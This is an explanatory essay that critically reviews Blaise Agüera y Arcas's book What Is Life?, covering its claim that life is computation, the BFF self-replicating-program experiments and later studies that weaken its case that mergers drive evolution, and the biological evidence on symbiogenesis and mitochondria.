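# Blaise Agüera y Arcas's What Is Life? and the symbiogenetic view of evolution

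## The book and its argument that life is computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Life?* (2025) is a short book about how life starts and why it becomes more complex. Agüera y Arcas argues that living things are literally computers, and that evolution takes its largest steps when simpler living things merge. He is a vice president at Google who trained as a physicist, worked on computational neuroscience (the study of what nerve cells compute) and founded a basic-research group there, Paradigms of Intelligence, in late 2023.

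A limited print edition came out in autumn 2024. Agüera y Arcas announced it in a post of 25 October, which The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, reproduced. MIT Press published the 170-page pocket-sized paperback on 11 March 2025, in a series it runs with Antikythera, a research programme that Benjamin Bratton directs. The same text forms chapter 1 of his longer *What Is Intelligence?*, published in September 2025, as he explains in Antikythera's *Acknowledgments* to that book. The chapter has thirteen sections, and the longer book adds a preface, an introduction and nine more chapters. Quotations below come from the free online edition of the chapter, Antikythera's *Origins*, which refers to later chapters, so the wording of the pocket edition may differ in places.

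### Schrödinger's question

The book shares its title with a 1944 book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who asked how living order can arise and last in a world that tends towards disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, rises in a closed system until the system reaches equilibrium. A dead bacterium in a beaker of water falls apart into simple molecules, while a live one with a supply of food fills the beaker with bacteria.

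The bacterium in the second beaker breaks no physical law. It takes in free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and creates more disorder in its surroundings than it removes from itself. The second law of thermodynamics permits this, but it gives no reason to expect bacteria to exist, let alone to give rise in time to animals and cities. Schrödinger suspected that living matter involved "other laws of physics" still unknown, and Agüera y Arcas proposes that the missing explanation lies in the theory of computation.

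A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, whether a molecule, a cell or a program. Mutation is a random change in a copy, and selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. In symbiogenesis, existing entities merge permanently to form a new kind of entity. For example, free-living bacteria became the mitochondria of larger cells, a theory the biologist Lynn Margulis championed. Agüera y Arcas uses the word more broadly than most biologists do, applying it to molecules and machines as well as organisms.

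The computing side goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine with a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. With the right table, such a machine can do any calculation that a person could do by hand. Turing also found tables that make the machine read a program from the tape and do whatever the program specifies. A machine with such a table, called a universal Turing machine, can carry out any computation given the right program. Any system that computes in this general way must have instructions that change the surroundings in ways later instructions can detect, and it must be able to branch, so that the next step depends on what the machine finds.

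### From copying to computing

Agüera y Arcas starts his argument with a problem about copying. He holds that a machine with internal parts cannot act as a template for more of itself the way a simple structure can. It is also hard to see how any machine could build something as complicated as itself without help from something more complicated.

In about 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this. He imagined a machine paddling around a reservoir of floating parts, gathering what it needs to build a copy of itself. It carries a tape of instructions. One component, machine A, reads the tape and assembles the parts in the order it gives, and another, machine B, copies the tape. If the tape contains the instructions for building A and B, the whole machine is a replicator.

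Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, sets out von Neumann's scheme in full, including a controller, C, that the book leaves out. Write I(X) for the tape that describes how to build some machine X. Then A and B do the following:

A + I(X) → A + I(X) + X

B + I(X) → B + 2 I(X)

The controller runs these steps in order, attaches one copy of the tape to the new machine and lets the pair go. Now let X be the whole apparatus, D = A + B + C. The outcome is

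D + I(D) → 2 (D + I(D))

There are now two machines, each with its own tape. This works only if A can build D, which Sayama points out is far from trivial.

Von Neumann's idea was to use the tape twice. Machine A interprets it, while machine B copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. The design also allows evolution without a fixed limit, because if the tape changes, A builds what the changed tape specifies and B copies the change. Von Neumann later designed such a machine on paper for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. Nobody ran it until 1994. The machine occupied 6,329 cells and its tape another 145,315, and it took 63 billion time steps to reproduce once.

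Agüera y Arcas says that cells work this way. DNA is the tape. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, are machine A, and DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, is machine B. The match is impressive because von Neumann had worked out the requirements before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953.

The last step of the argument is that building from a tape requires computation. The machine must loop through the instructions and branch on what it reads. For example, if the next three letters are CGA, it adds the amino acid arginine, and if they are UAG, it stops. Computers follow instructions in the same way, so Agüera y Arcas concludes that DNA is literally a program and life is literally computational.

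### How well the premises hold

A seed crystal copies its pattern without a program, because molecules from the liquid settle onto it in the arrangement already there. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges this and sets crystals aside as trivially simple. That is reasonable, but it means his claim covers only more complex replicators, and later in the Antikythera edition he writes, without that qualification, that "replicators are inherently computational".

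RNA is a harder case than crystals. It can act as a template for its own copying and also fold into shapes that work like enzymes. In the "RNA world" account of life's origin, which Agüera y Arcas treats as a serious possibility, the early replicators had no separate machine A. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) reviews several small self-copying patterns that computer scientists have built since the 1980s. Christopher Langton's loop, 86 cells in size, copies itself from an internal description but is not a universal computer. Jesús Ibáñez and colleagues made loops that copy themselves by inspecting their own structure, without a separate description. So in some simulated worlds, a structure with parts can serve as the original for its own copy. Von Neumann proved that a tape is enough, but not that every complex replicator needs one. The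 better argument for the tape concerns heredity, since a machine that copies its own body will also copy its wear and damage.

The comparison with the cell is imprecise where the argument depends on it most. Agüera y Arcas admits in a note that he takes "poetic license" in treating the ribosome as machine A, since it is only one part of a larger machine A spread through the cell. A ribosome makes only proteins, and it works from an RNA transcript of the DNA. Ribosomes also contain a great deal of RNA, which other enzymes make, so ribosomes don't build new ribosomes on their own. These gaps don't defeat the argument, because the cell as a whole does build a new cell while following inherited instructions.

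In the example of CGA and UAG, a ribosome applies a fixed table of 64 three-letter words until it meets a stop signal. A device with a small, fixed memory could do that, but a universal computer must also store results and come back to them. Cells have richer machinery, in which proteins switch genes on and off and those genes yield further proteins, and a case for general computation in the cell would have to rest on that machinery. The abstract of a talk Agüera y Arcas gave in September 2025, Harvard Kennedy School's *A Computational View of Life and Intelligence* (2025), credits von Neumann with the idea that "general computation is at the heart of any living system", which is a much bigger claim than that cells follow coded instructions.

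Agüera y Arcas calls machines A and B Turing machines, but Sayama, following Barry McMullin, warns that writers have often overstated the likeness between Turing machines and constructors. A Turing machine's head can be separate from the symbols it works on, whereas a constructor has to be made of the same parts it handles and obey the same physics. Universality also means something different for each, since a universal computer can reproduce the behaviour of every other computer, while a universal constructor can build everything in some given set of products.

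### Whether computation guarantees replication

The book also argues in the other direction, from computation to life. Agüera y Arcas concludes from his simulations that life "arises spontaneously whenever conditions permit", and he lists those conditions as an environment that supports computation, some randomness and enough time. His evidence comes mainly from BFF, an experiment in which random programs run on one another and self-copying programs appear. Theory might also seem to support his conclusion, since any system able to run every program can run one that prints its own text.

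Cotler and colleagues proved that universal computation does not guarantee self-replication. They built a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can run a universal Turing machine but in which self-replication is impossible. Their test for replication is lenient, requiring only that some bounded pattern lasting at least two time steps can give rise to arbitrarily many copies, each going through the same changes.

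In their automaton, heads like those of Turing machines move along a shared tape. Each head leaves an arrow in every cell it exits, showing which way it went. A head halts permanently if it is about to enter a cell marked by another head or if it ends up next to another head. A single head on a blank tape never meets an obstacle, so it can compute anything computable. With several heads, none can get past its neighbour's starting point, so each is confined to its own stretch of tape. No new heads appear, and a disturbance in one region cannot spread without limit. The number of copies of any pattern is therefore bounded, except for patterns that already filled the background at the start.

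This system is artificial and designed to fail, whereas molecules in chemistry can interact. Still, the theorem means that we cannot infer that a world can contain life just because it can compute. Cotler and colleagues also prove that an automaton able to simulate every other automaton of its dimension, region by region, always supports self-replication. Conway's Game of Life, the best-known automaton, is one of these. Even where replicators are possible, they may not arise unaided. For the Game of Life, Cotler and colleagues can only conjecture that on a large enough board some fixed share of random starting positions leads to self-replication.

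They also distinguish copying a description from building a computer to run it. A program that prints its own text does only the first. In von Neumann's design, the replicator contains the machinery that builds its offspring, and the offspring gets that machinery too. In experiments with populations of programs, including BFF, the interpreter that executes the code is part of the simulated world's "laws of physics", so no program has to construct it. By this standard, BFF demonstrates only machine B, because machine A is built into the simulation.

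The objection has merit, but the difference is one of degree. Cells also rely on physical processes they don't control in detail. For example, a new protein folds into shape largely through the forces between its own atoms. Still, a BFF program does not have to make anything like the ribosomes that a cell must make for itself. The experiment therefore does not address the part of Schrödinger's question about how such machinery originated.

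### Dynamic stability and the second law

To explain why replicators should appear and last, Agüera y Arcas uses the chemist Addy Pross's concept of "dynamic kinetic stability". A stone sculpture persists by staying as it is, and every knock wears it down. DNA is chemically fragile by comparison, but its sequence can outlast any stone because new copies keep replacing the old. Agüera y Arcas shortens the term to "dynamic stability" and uses it to mean persistence through continual copying or repair, so that it covers programs as well as molecules.

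He then makes the bold claim that Darwinian selection is equivalent to the second law once "stability" includes the stability of populations of replicators. Pross similarly argues that matter tends to change from less stable to more stable forms. In ordinary chemistry the more stable form is the one nearer equilibrium, and among replicators it is the one that copies itself more effectively.

Some of this argument can be derived from mathematics and physics. If two replicators have net growth rates (births minus deaths) of r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their numbers changes in proportion to e^((r₁ − r₂)t). The faster-growing one comes to predominate, and if room is limited it crowds the other out. Selection therefore follows from the arithmetic of growth. Thermodynamics also implies that physical replicators need a supply of free energy and maintain their order by increasing disorder elsewhere.

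The equivalence is an analogy that rests on using the word "stability" for two different things. Entropy does not appear in the arithmetic, and a growth rate is a different quantity. The two kinds of stability even conflict, since a system at equilibrium needs no upkeep but a population of bacteria dies when it reaches equilibrium. Agüera y Arcas partly concedes the point in a note, where he likens thermodynamic stability to a fixed point and Pross's kind to a cycle. Entropy in a closed system also never decreases, whereas selection can cycle among types when the success of one depends on which others are present. Selection also takes place in BFF, which, as he says, has no concept of energy.

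Agüera y Arcas also argues that life needs a supply of energy because it computes, and computation generally involves irreversible steps that use up free energy. Reversible computing is possible in theory, however. Cotler and colleagues show that reversible automata, whose every step can run backwards, can host universal self-replicators. But they also point out that a reversible automaton that starts from a fully random configuration stays just as random at every later step, so order cannot emerge from noise. Order can emerge in BFF because each copied byte overwrites another. The fundamental laws of physics are very nearly reversible, so on Earth it is sunlight and chemical energy that allow order to emerge. This need for energy seems to connect computation to Schrödinger's question more firmly than the claimed equivalence does, and it means that life's origin required an energy supply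 as well as the capacity to compute.

### The definition of life

Agüera y Arcas defines life as "self-modifying computronium arising from selection for dynamic stability", and adds that it evolves as simpler stable things join together. "Computronium" means matter organised so that it computes, and he lets it cover any medium, including bytes in a simulation. "Self-modifying" means that the code can read and write code, which it must do to build, repair or copy the thing it belongs to. "Arising from selection" excludes a machine that an engineer simply designs to compute. "Dynamic stability" means persistence through copying or repair, which is what the selection favours. The definition does not require reproduction or any particular chemistry.

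He says in Antikythera's *Preface* that he does not offer this as a way to settle disputed cases, but applying it to a few is the quickest way to see what it commits him to.

A mule is sterile, so it fails the textbook definition of life, which lists reproduction among the required abilities. It counts as alive under Agüera y Arcas's definition with little difficulty, because it grows and heals. But the selection took place among horses and donkeys, and no lineage of mules has ever competed with another, so "arising from selection" has to include selection among the mule's ancestors.

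A virus is a less clear case, because whether it qualifies depends on whether one examines the particle alone or together with the cell. The particle computes and repairs nothing outside a cell, but once it is inside, the cell's ribosomes carry out its instructions and it multiplies. Its lineage is dynamically stable in Pross's sense, but the host's machinery does the computing. A definition popular among astrobiologists, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", has the same problem, and Agüera y Arcas criticises it for excluding parasites.

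Agüera y Arcas says the Earth passes the test, relying on Daisyworld, a model that James Lovelock and Andrew Watson published in 1983. Its imaginary planet has only black and white daisies. Both grow best at 72.5°F (22.5°C) and not at all below 41°F or above 104°F. Black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, and white daisies cool it by reflecting sunlight. When the sun is weak, the black daisies do better and spread, which raises the temperature. As the sun brightens, the white daisies take over and lower it. Together they keep the planet near the best temperature for growth while the sun's output doubles, which would warm a lifeless planet from 32°F to 140°F.

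The physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker disagrees with Agüera y Arcas that the Earth is alive. She argues that it is not, because there is only one of it, and that it would become alive only if it reproduced by colonising another planet. Agüera y Arcas replies that his definition requires dynamic stability, which a single planet can have, and that selection can act on a planet's living parts even when the planet has no rivals.

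Daisyworld supports the first half of that reply better than the second. The daisies compete to grow, and a steady temperature is a side effect of their competition. No planet has been selected over others for being stable, so the Earth arose from selection for the persistence of its inhabitants. The side effect depends on how the model is set up. A species that warmed its surroundings and grew faster the hotter they became would drive the temperature away from any steady value. If "selection for dynamic stability" means selection among the things whose stability is in question, Walker has the stronger argument. If selection among the parts is enough, the Earth qualifies, but so might many other collections of living things.

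A phone by itself does not meet Agüera y Arcas's definition of life. It runs programs, but it does not heal a cracked screen or make more phones, and engineers mostly avoid code that rewrites itself because it is hard to debug. He notes one exception, the computer virus. Yet there are more phones each year, and people repair broken ones, so he prefers to count phones and their users together as one living system, with technology as part of life. The same choice of boundary decides the case of the virus, and the definition has no rule for where to draw that boundary.

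## The experiment in which random code began to copy itself

In late 2023, Agüera y Arcas and several colleagues started work on BFF, a simulation that gives its random programs no goal and no score. The book relies on BFF to support its claims that life arises easily and that mergers between replicators supply most of evolution's novelty. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. In July 2026, Agüera y Arcas co-wrote another paper on BFF, with results that count against the claim about mergers.

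### How BFF works

The 2024 version starts with a soup of 2^17 (131,072) tapes, each a string of 64 random bytes. The simulation picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end, runs the 128 bytes as a single program, then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. An epoch is one round of these pairings across the soup. Background mutation also changes bytes at random, at a low rate (0.024% by default).

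BFF adapts Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language from 1993. A BFF program has no input or output and can only read and write the tape it sits on, so it can overwrite the code there. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Four move two heads left or right along the tape, two raise or lower a byte by one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and the last two are a pair of brackets that make loops. The machine skips all other bytes. A random tape holds two or three instructions on average, so very little happens at first.

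The book describes a stripped-down variant with seven instructions, in which the first two bytes of the tape set the heads' starting positions. The 2024 results below come from the ten-instruction version.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues show one replicator from their runs, tidied so that only its working instructions are visible. Its core is the loop `[{.>]`. Both heads start on the first byte of the joined tape, and the loop then does the following:

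- `{` moves the writing head one place left, which on the first pass takes it round to the far end of the tape.
- `.` copies the byte under the reading head to the writing head's position.
- `>` moves the reading head one place right.
- `]` returns to the start of the loop, unless the reading head is now over a zero.

So the program copies byte 1 to position 128, byte 2 to position 127, and so on. After 64 passes, or about 260 of the 8,192 steps allowed, the second tape holds the contents of the first in reverse order. The copy still works, unlike most reversed programs, because the program is a palindrome, with `]>.{[` at its other end.

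Programs had evolved inside computers long before this. In the 1950s Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of memory cells with numbers. Each number copied itself to a cell as many places away as its own value, and could copy again if it landed where another number had been. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, and Barricelli concluded that evolution needs symbiogenesis to start. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, repeated some of his experiments. They note that his worlds with uniform rules produced such groups but not open-ended evolution.

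Tierra and Avida, two systems from the 1990s, run programs that mutate and compete, but their designers start them off with a hand-written replicator. In 1996, A. N. Pargellis began with random code instead, and replicators appeared through lucky starting tapes or mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore presented the cause of replication, rather than the random start, as new in BFF. They argued that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

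### Measuring a takeover

A takeover is the sudden change in which copies of one replicator, or a few, come to fill the soup. To detect it, the team measured order as

order = byte entropy − compressed size per byte

with both terms in bits. Byte entropy is highest, at 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. The compressed size shows how much of the soup a file compressor cannot predict from patterns.

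In a random soup, the entropy is 8 bits and the compressor saves nothing, so the order is about 8 − 8 = 0. If the soup consists of copies of one 64-byte tape, the compressor stores the tape once and then refers back to it, so the compressed size per byte is close to 0. A 64-byte tape has at most 64 different values, which limits the entropy to log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the order is at most 6. In a soup of only zeros, both terms are 0, so the soup doesn't count as ordered.

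The team ran each of several conditions 1,000 times. Under the default settings, replicators took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs. In another condition, the team turned off mutation and fixed the schedule of pairings, so no new randomness entered after the start. Replicators still took over in about 50% of runs. When the team stopped the runs after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000, compared with 22% when the team planted one working replicator in the soup.

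The short runs were long enough for a takeover, since a replicator that doubles every epoch needs only 17 doublings to fill the soup. Many planted replicators failed because the other tape's code runs first half the time and may destroy them. If replicators present by chance at the start did about as well as planted ones, roughly one soup in 70 started with one. Chance at the start therefore explains few of the takeovers in the long runs. Background mutation isn't necessary either.

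The team took this as sufficient evidence that self-modification and interaction were the main cause. But when one program writes a stray byte into another, the effect may be no different from a mutation. To show that interaction produces replicators more effectively than chance does, they needed to compare it with tapes that change at random and never interact.

### The book's case for mergers

Agüera y Arcas asks how complicated programs arise in the runs without mutation. In the Antikythera edition, he answers that very small replicators exist almost from the beginning. A single instruction sometimes turns a byte elsewhere into another instruction, and since only code can produce code, instructions accumulate. They then form sets whose members promote one another's copying, followed by short loops that copy stretches of tape to arbitrary places. These fragments overwrite each other, but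 they also join up, and a combination that copies better than its parts spreads as a unit. Eventually one such combination copies whole tapes and takes over the soup.

He calls this process "far more important than random mutation in generating novelty". He also says it continues after the takeover, as more pieces of code settle in the unused bytes of a replicating tape. Some of them protect their host by making extra copies of its code.

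Agüera y Arcas's best evidence is a record of where each byte came from. In the run he illustrates, the first replicator to copy the whole tape appears after just under 6 million interactions and is made of modified copies of a shorter, imperfect one. This single run shows that replicators can form this way, but not that they have to.

His argument from improbability is weaker. He says the starting soup has too few random bytes to contain more than a few instructions in a row. But BFF skips inert bytes, so a replicator's instructions can be scattered along the tape.

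Agüera y Arcas also predicts an "event horizon". Imperfect replicators are unstable, so the first full replicator should displace them, become the template for everything after it and erase independent traces of what came before. He suggests that the same thing happened on Earth with the last common ancestor of all living cells. The erasure is very plausible in a soup of fixed size, because every copy overwrites something.

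The claim about the template is less certain. In the one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced in detail, the first replicator emerged at epoch 2,355. It could not tolerate zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators took over. The event horizon also makes the case for mergers harder to test in nature, since it would erase the evidence of how the first replicator arose, whether by merger or by luck.

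Agüera y Arcas made stronger claims in his 2025 talks. In the Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he credits symbiogenesis with producing complicated programs quickly and without mutation. He gave the keynote at ALife 2025, an artificial-life conference, on 9 October, and Stepney (2025) confirms in *ALife 2025 day 4* that symbiogenesis was a theme.

A summary of that keynote, Stellar Moments' *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026), describes an experiment missing from the book's chapter. Agüera y Arcas traced which earlier replicators had contributed bytes to each new one, and cancelled any interaction that would make this family tree more than about 24 levels deep. This blocked only about one interaction in a thousand, yet no takeover occurred. According to the summary, he presented this as proof that complex programs need a deep history of mergers.

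### Random search against interaction

That experiment could detect a replicator only if it took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, could test each tape directly. Their detector pairs a program with random noise, runs the pair, then pairs the offspring with fresh noise, and repeats this for five generations. It runs several independent trials and counts how many of the 64 byte positions come out the same in at least three trials. A program counts as a replicator if it scores 48 or more, though the results barely change with cut-offs as low as about 20.

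They mainly used a variant of BFF with only one copying instruction, and got very similar results with other variants. On average, BFF produced its first replicator after 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction yields two altered tapes to test, so this comes to 5 million programs.

They then removed interaction and looked for replicators that arose by chance alone. In one set of tests they generated every tape afresh, and in another they changed only a small share of bytes at each step. They drew the new bytes from four different mixes. The table shows how many million programs they tested for each replicator found. The comparable figure for BFF is 5 million.

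| Source of new bytes | Whole tape new | 1 byte in 50 | 1 byte in 100 | 1 byte in 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 | 200 | 440 | 950 |
| Frequencies BFF itself writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 | 10 | 19 | 35 |
| Half instructions, half inert bytes | 0.45 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction half | 0.094 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.9 |

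The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one tape apart, which makes exact copying easier. With whole new tapes, this last mix needed about 53 times fewer programs than BFF. The paper gives a factor of 25, which fits a comparison with BFF's interactions rather than its programs.

In the variants they studied, BFF changes 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 bytes per interaction before a takeover. At those rates, mutation that treats all byte values alike is 40 to 190 times slower than BFF, while the best tuned mix is about 3 to 10 times faster. So whether BFF is faster than mutation depends on which kind of mutation is the fair comparison.

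Agüera y Arcas could reply that the tuned mixes were designed by people who already knew that instructions are useful, whereas in BFF instructions had to become common without that help. He would be right, and this supports his point that code begets code. But adding plenty of instructions is a crude hint that involves no fragments, copying or ancestry, and it was enough to outperform BFF by a factor of 11 when every tape was new. Knierim and colleagues compare such a mix to a soup already rich in the precursors of life, and real chemistry need not start from anything like uniform noise.

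The mix with BFF's own byte frequencies draws each byte independently, which keeps the proportions but destroys every combination that BFF has built up. Whole tapes made this way still yielded replicators three times faster than BFF did. At BFF's rates of change, however, the same mix was 2 to 7 times slower than BFF, so interaction may contribute something beyond a better choice of bytes. If so, the contribution looks modest.

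Knierim and colleagues also repeated the blocking experiment. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before, and cancelled interactions whose mergers had too deep a history or too many distinct parents. Replicators still appeared, and even a limit of 2 slowed their appearance only somewhat. Even with all copying banned, so that programs could only raise or lower bytes by one, 40% of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over.

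Blocking deep mergers does keep the soup from filling with replicators, as observed in 2025, but it doesn't keep replicators from arising, so the conclusion drawn from that observation doesn't hold. A takeover was the wrong sign to look for, because a replicator spreads by copying and the block cancels some copying.

### Which of the book's claims survive

The new results undercut the claim that the first replicators in BFF arise more from mergers than from random change. They also remove the support for the book's broader statement that BFF "suggests that symbiogenesis is a more important driver of evolutionary innovation than random mutation". Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different sources. But they no longer consider BFF's interactions an effective model of it, and they describe finding a good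 model as an open problem. This is a substantial retreat, because Agüera y Arcas is one of Knierim's coauthors. The case for mergers in living things now has to rest on biological evidence, including evidence from genomes.

Other claims still hold. Replicators arise from random code without a designer or a goal, even without background mutation. They take over suddenly, and only when tapes interact, because tapes that mutate separately cannot spread. A successful replicator tends to erase its precursors, however it arose.

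Knierim and colleagues did not test the book's account of how complexity grows after a takeover, so mergers may matter more at that stage. Their result also does not imply that random search would find a long and intricate program. Replicators in BFF can be very short (the minimal copying routine is four bytes), and random search finds short programs most easily.

### A universal language that stayed random

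Agüera y Arcas concludes in the book that life arises "whenever conditions permit", and in his Long Now talk he extends this to "pretty much any universe" with randomness and computation. The 2024 paper already contained a counterexample in SUBLEQ, a universal language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. He and his colleagues ran soups of random SUBLEQ tapes through billions of executions, and the soups stayed almost perfectly random.

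Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ. The shortest one the team could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they put one in a soup, it often took over quickly. But the first one is unlikely to arise on its own. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular string is 1 in 2^200, or about 1 in 10^60. Many different strings might work, which improves the odds, but a random search is still very unlikely to find one.

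At the other extreme, the team tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself. Replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. Yet when the team adapted the same instructions to one long continuous tape, no replicators appeared unless they planted one, so small changes to the rules can evidently determine whether replicators arise on their own.

The team suggests that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal but is probably not the only factor. That seems right, and it means the book's list of conditions (computation, some randomness and enough time) is too short. One could defend the list by stretching "enough time", since random mutation would eventually produce a SUBLEQ replicator too, but the list would then give no indication of how readily life arises. The chapter mentions SUBLEQ as an example of a minimal language but leaves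 out the failed search. SUBLEQ is a more direct problem for a theory of life's origin than Cotler and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns worlds where replication is impossible, while in SUBLEQ replication is possible but did not arise in the search.

### Copying and problem-solving together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, another paper from Agüera y Arcas's group, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether replicators that arise unaided can learn to do more than copy themselves. They used 2^19 random programs of 32 bytes each, written for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a different polynomial to compute. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops.

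In each epoch the simulation tests a program on three inputs. If the program gets all three right, its probability of interacting rises from 0.3 to as much as 1, minus a penalty for slow calculation. The simulation never copies a successful program, so a solution can spread only if the program also contains code to copy itself. Partners usually come from neighbouring cells in the same niche, but 5% of the time the simulation draws one from the whole population.

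Copying and problem-solving did evolve together. The first replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that filled the whole tape. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved problems fell. Later replicators used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes and left space for calculation, so the number rose again. The compact replicators eventually took over even without problems to solve, because they withstand mutation better, but the problems sped up the takeover considerably.

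The niches solved hard problems only when they were linked. Without exchange, they solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials, and too much exchange also hurt performance. Cicala and colleagues then gave single problems to isolated populations, each 32 times the size of a niche. These populations solved at most 15 of the simplest problems. In the linked system, solutions to easy problems spread to other niches and became starting points for solving harder problems.

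The paper offers little support for reading this as the creative merging that the book describes. Cicala and colleagues did not study symbiogenesis systematically, and most of the successful replicators they inspected reproduced asexually. They also ran a version in which the simulation itself made exact copies of whole programs, so that mutation was the only source of heritable change. This version kept the linked niches and solved more of the hard problems than the one in which programs had to evolve their own copying.

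## Does evolution advance mainly by merger?

Agüera y Arcas divides evolution into two processes. When a lineage branches, mutation and selection fit each branch to its own way of life, as with the beaks of Darwin's finches, but he says the branches are generally no more complex than their ancestor. When separate replicators join permanently, the whole is more complex than its parts, and mutation and selection can then act on a new kind of entity. He compares this to the first spear with a shaft, which nobody could have made by reshaping stone points alone. Parts have to exist before the whole they form, so on his account mergers also give evolution its direction, from simple to complex.

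He presents this as an addition to Darwin. "Classical evolution isn't wrong; it just misses half of the story," he writes in the Antikythera edition, and he calls the missing half the faster and more creative one. Later in the chapter he claims more broadly that classical theory is a special case of symbiogenesis. He likens a point mutation, a change to one letter of DNA, to a tiny parasite that relies on its host to copy it. The two positions don't fit together well, because if mutation is itself a kind of merger, it makes no sense to ask which of the two contributes more.

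The 2026 reassessment of BFF removed the experiment's support for the thesis, so the thesis now depends on evidence from biology. Mergers have certainly happened, but there is much less evidence that they produced most of evolution's novelty or that they explain the growth of complexity.

### Mitochondria and chloroplasts

In the early twentieth century, the Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowski proposed a theory of symbiogenesis, in which chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, descend from free-living bacteria. Ivan Wallin suggested in 1927 that mitochondria, which release energy from food, also began as bacteria, according to *Symbiogenesis and cell evolution*. Biologists largely overlooked these ideas until Lynn Margulis, then publishing as Lynn Sagan, revived them in a 1967 paper that several journals had rejected, as *Symbiosis is woman* recounts. Agüera y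 Arcas credits her with discovering the origin of mitochondria, which omits Wallin's earlier proposal. But *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* identifies her paper as one of the first two to trace mitochondria and chloroplasts to separate bacterial ancestors.

Mitochondria still carry some of their own DNA, but their genomes have at most 66 protein-coding genes, compared with thousands in a free-living bacterium, as Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*. In humans and yeast, the cell's nucleus now holds the genes for about 99% of mitochondrial proteins.

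Many other organisms have taken in partners that live inside their cells or organs. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* credits these partnerships with letting hosts make their own food or use nitrogen from the air, and with making coral reefs possible. The thesis is most convincing here, because one merger can provide a whole working metabolism that mutation would have to build in many steps.

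Margulis eventually argued, with Dorion Sagan, that new species always arise by symbiogenesis. *Not only termites should be alarmed*, a review of their book in Times Higher Education, quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr's reply that nothing indicates that any of the 10,000 species of birds or 4,500 species of mammals originated that way. Agüera y Arcas doesn't go as far as Margulis, since finches arise by branching in his account.

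### How much of the complex cell came first

Animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, whose cells keep DNA in a nucleus and have an internal skeleton and a system of membrane compartments. The host that took in the mitochondrion belonged to the archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus, and its closest known living relatives are the Asgard archaea. Some biologists think the mitochondrion came early and supplied the energy that a large, complex cell needs. Others think it came late, after the host had developed most of the other features. An early date would support Agüera y Arcas's thesis more strongly, because the merger would then have set off the development of those features.

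Recent genetic studies mostly favour a late merger. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) dated gene duplications from before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. When a gene duplicates, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes and takes on a new one. The differences between the copies show roughly how long ago they separated, provided fossils date other branches of the tree. The method, a relaxed molecular clock, allows the rate of change to vary between lineages.

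Kay and colleagues dated 135 gene families, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria. The host's lineage split from other known archaea about 3 billion years ago. Duplications in genes from the mitochondrion's ancestor began about 2.2 billion years ago, which the team takes as a sign that the merger was under way. By then, 85% of the duplications in the host's genes had happened, including many in genes for the cell's skeleton, membrane compartments and nucleus. The team adds that this doesn't mean the host was already as large or complex as a modern eukaryotic cell.

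The duplications also show how new functions can arise without a merger. Archaea have one RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Eukaryotes have three, which specialise in making the RNA of ribosomes, the messages that specify proteins, and various small RNAs. The three enzymes arose between about 2.9 and 2.3 billion years ago, when the genes for the single ancestral enzyme duplicated and the copies diverged. If duplication counts as mutation, they are a clear counterexample to Agüera y Arcas's claim that mutation can only express variation "already latent in the genetic space".

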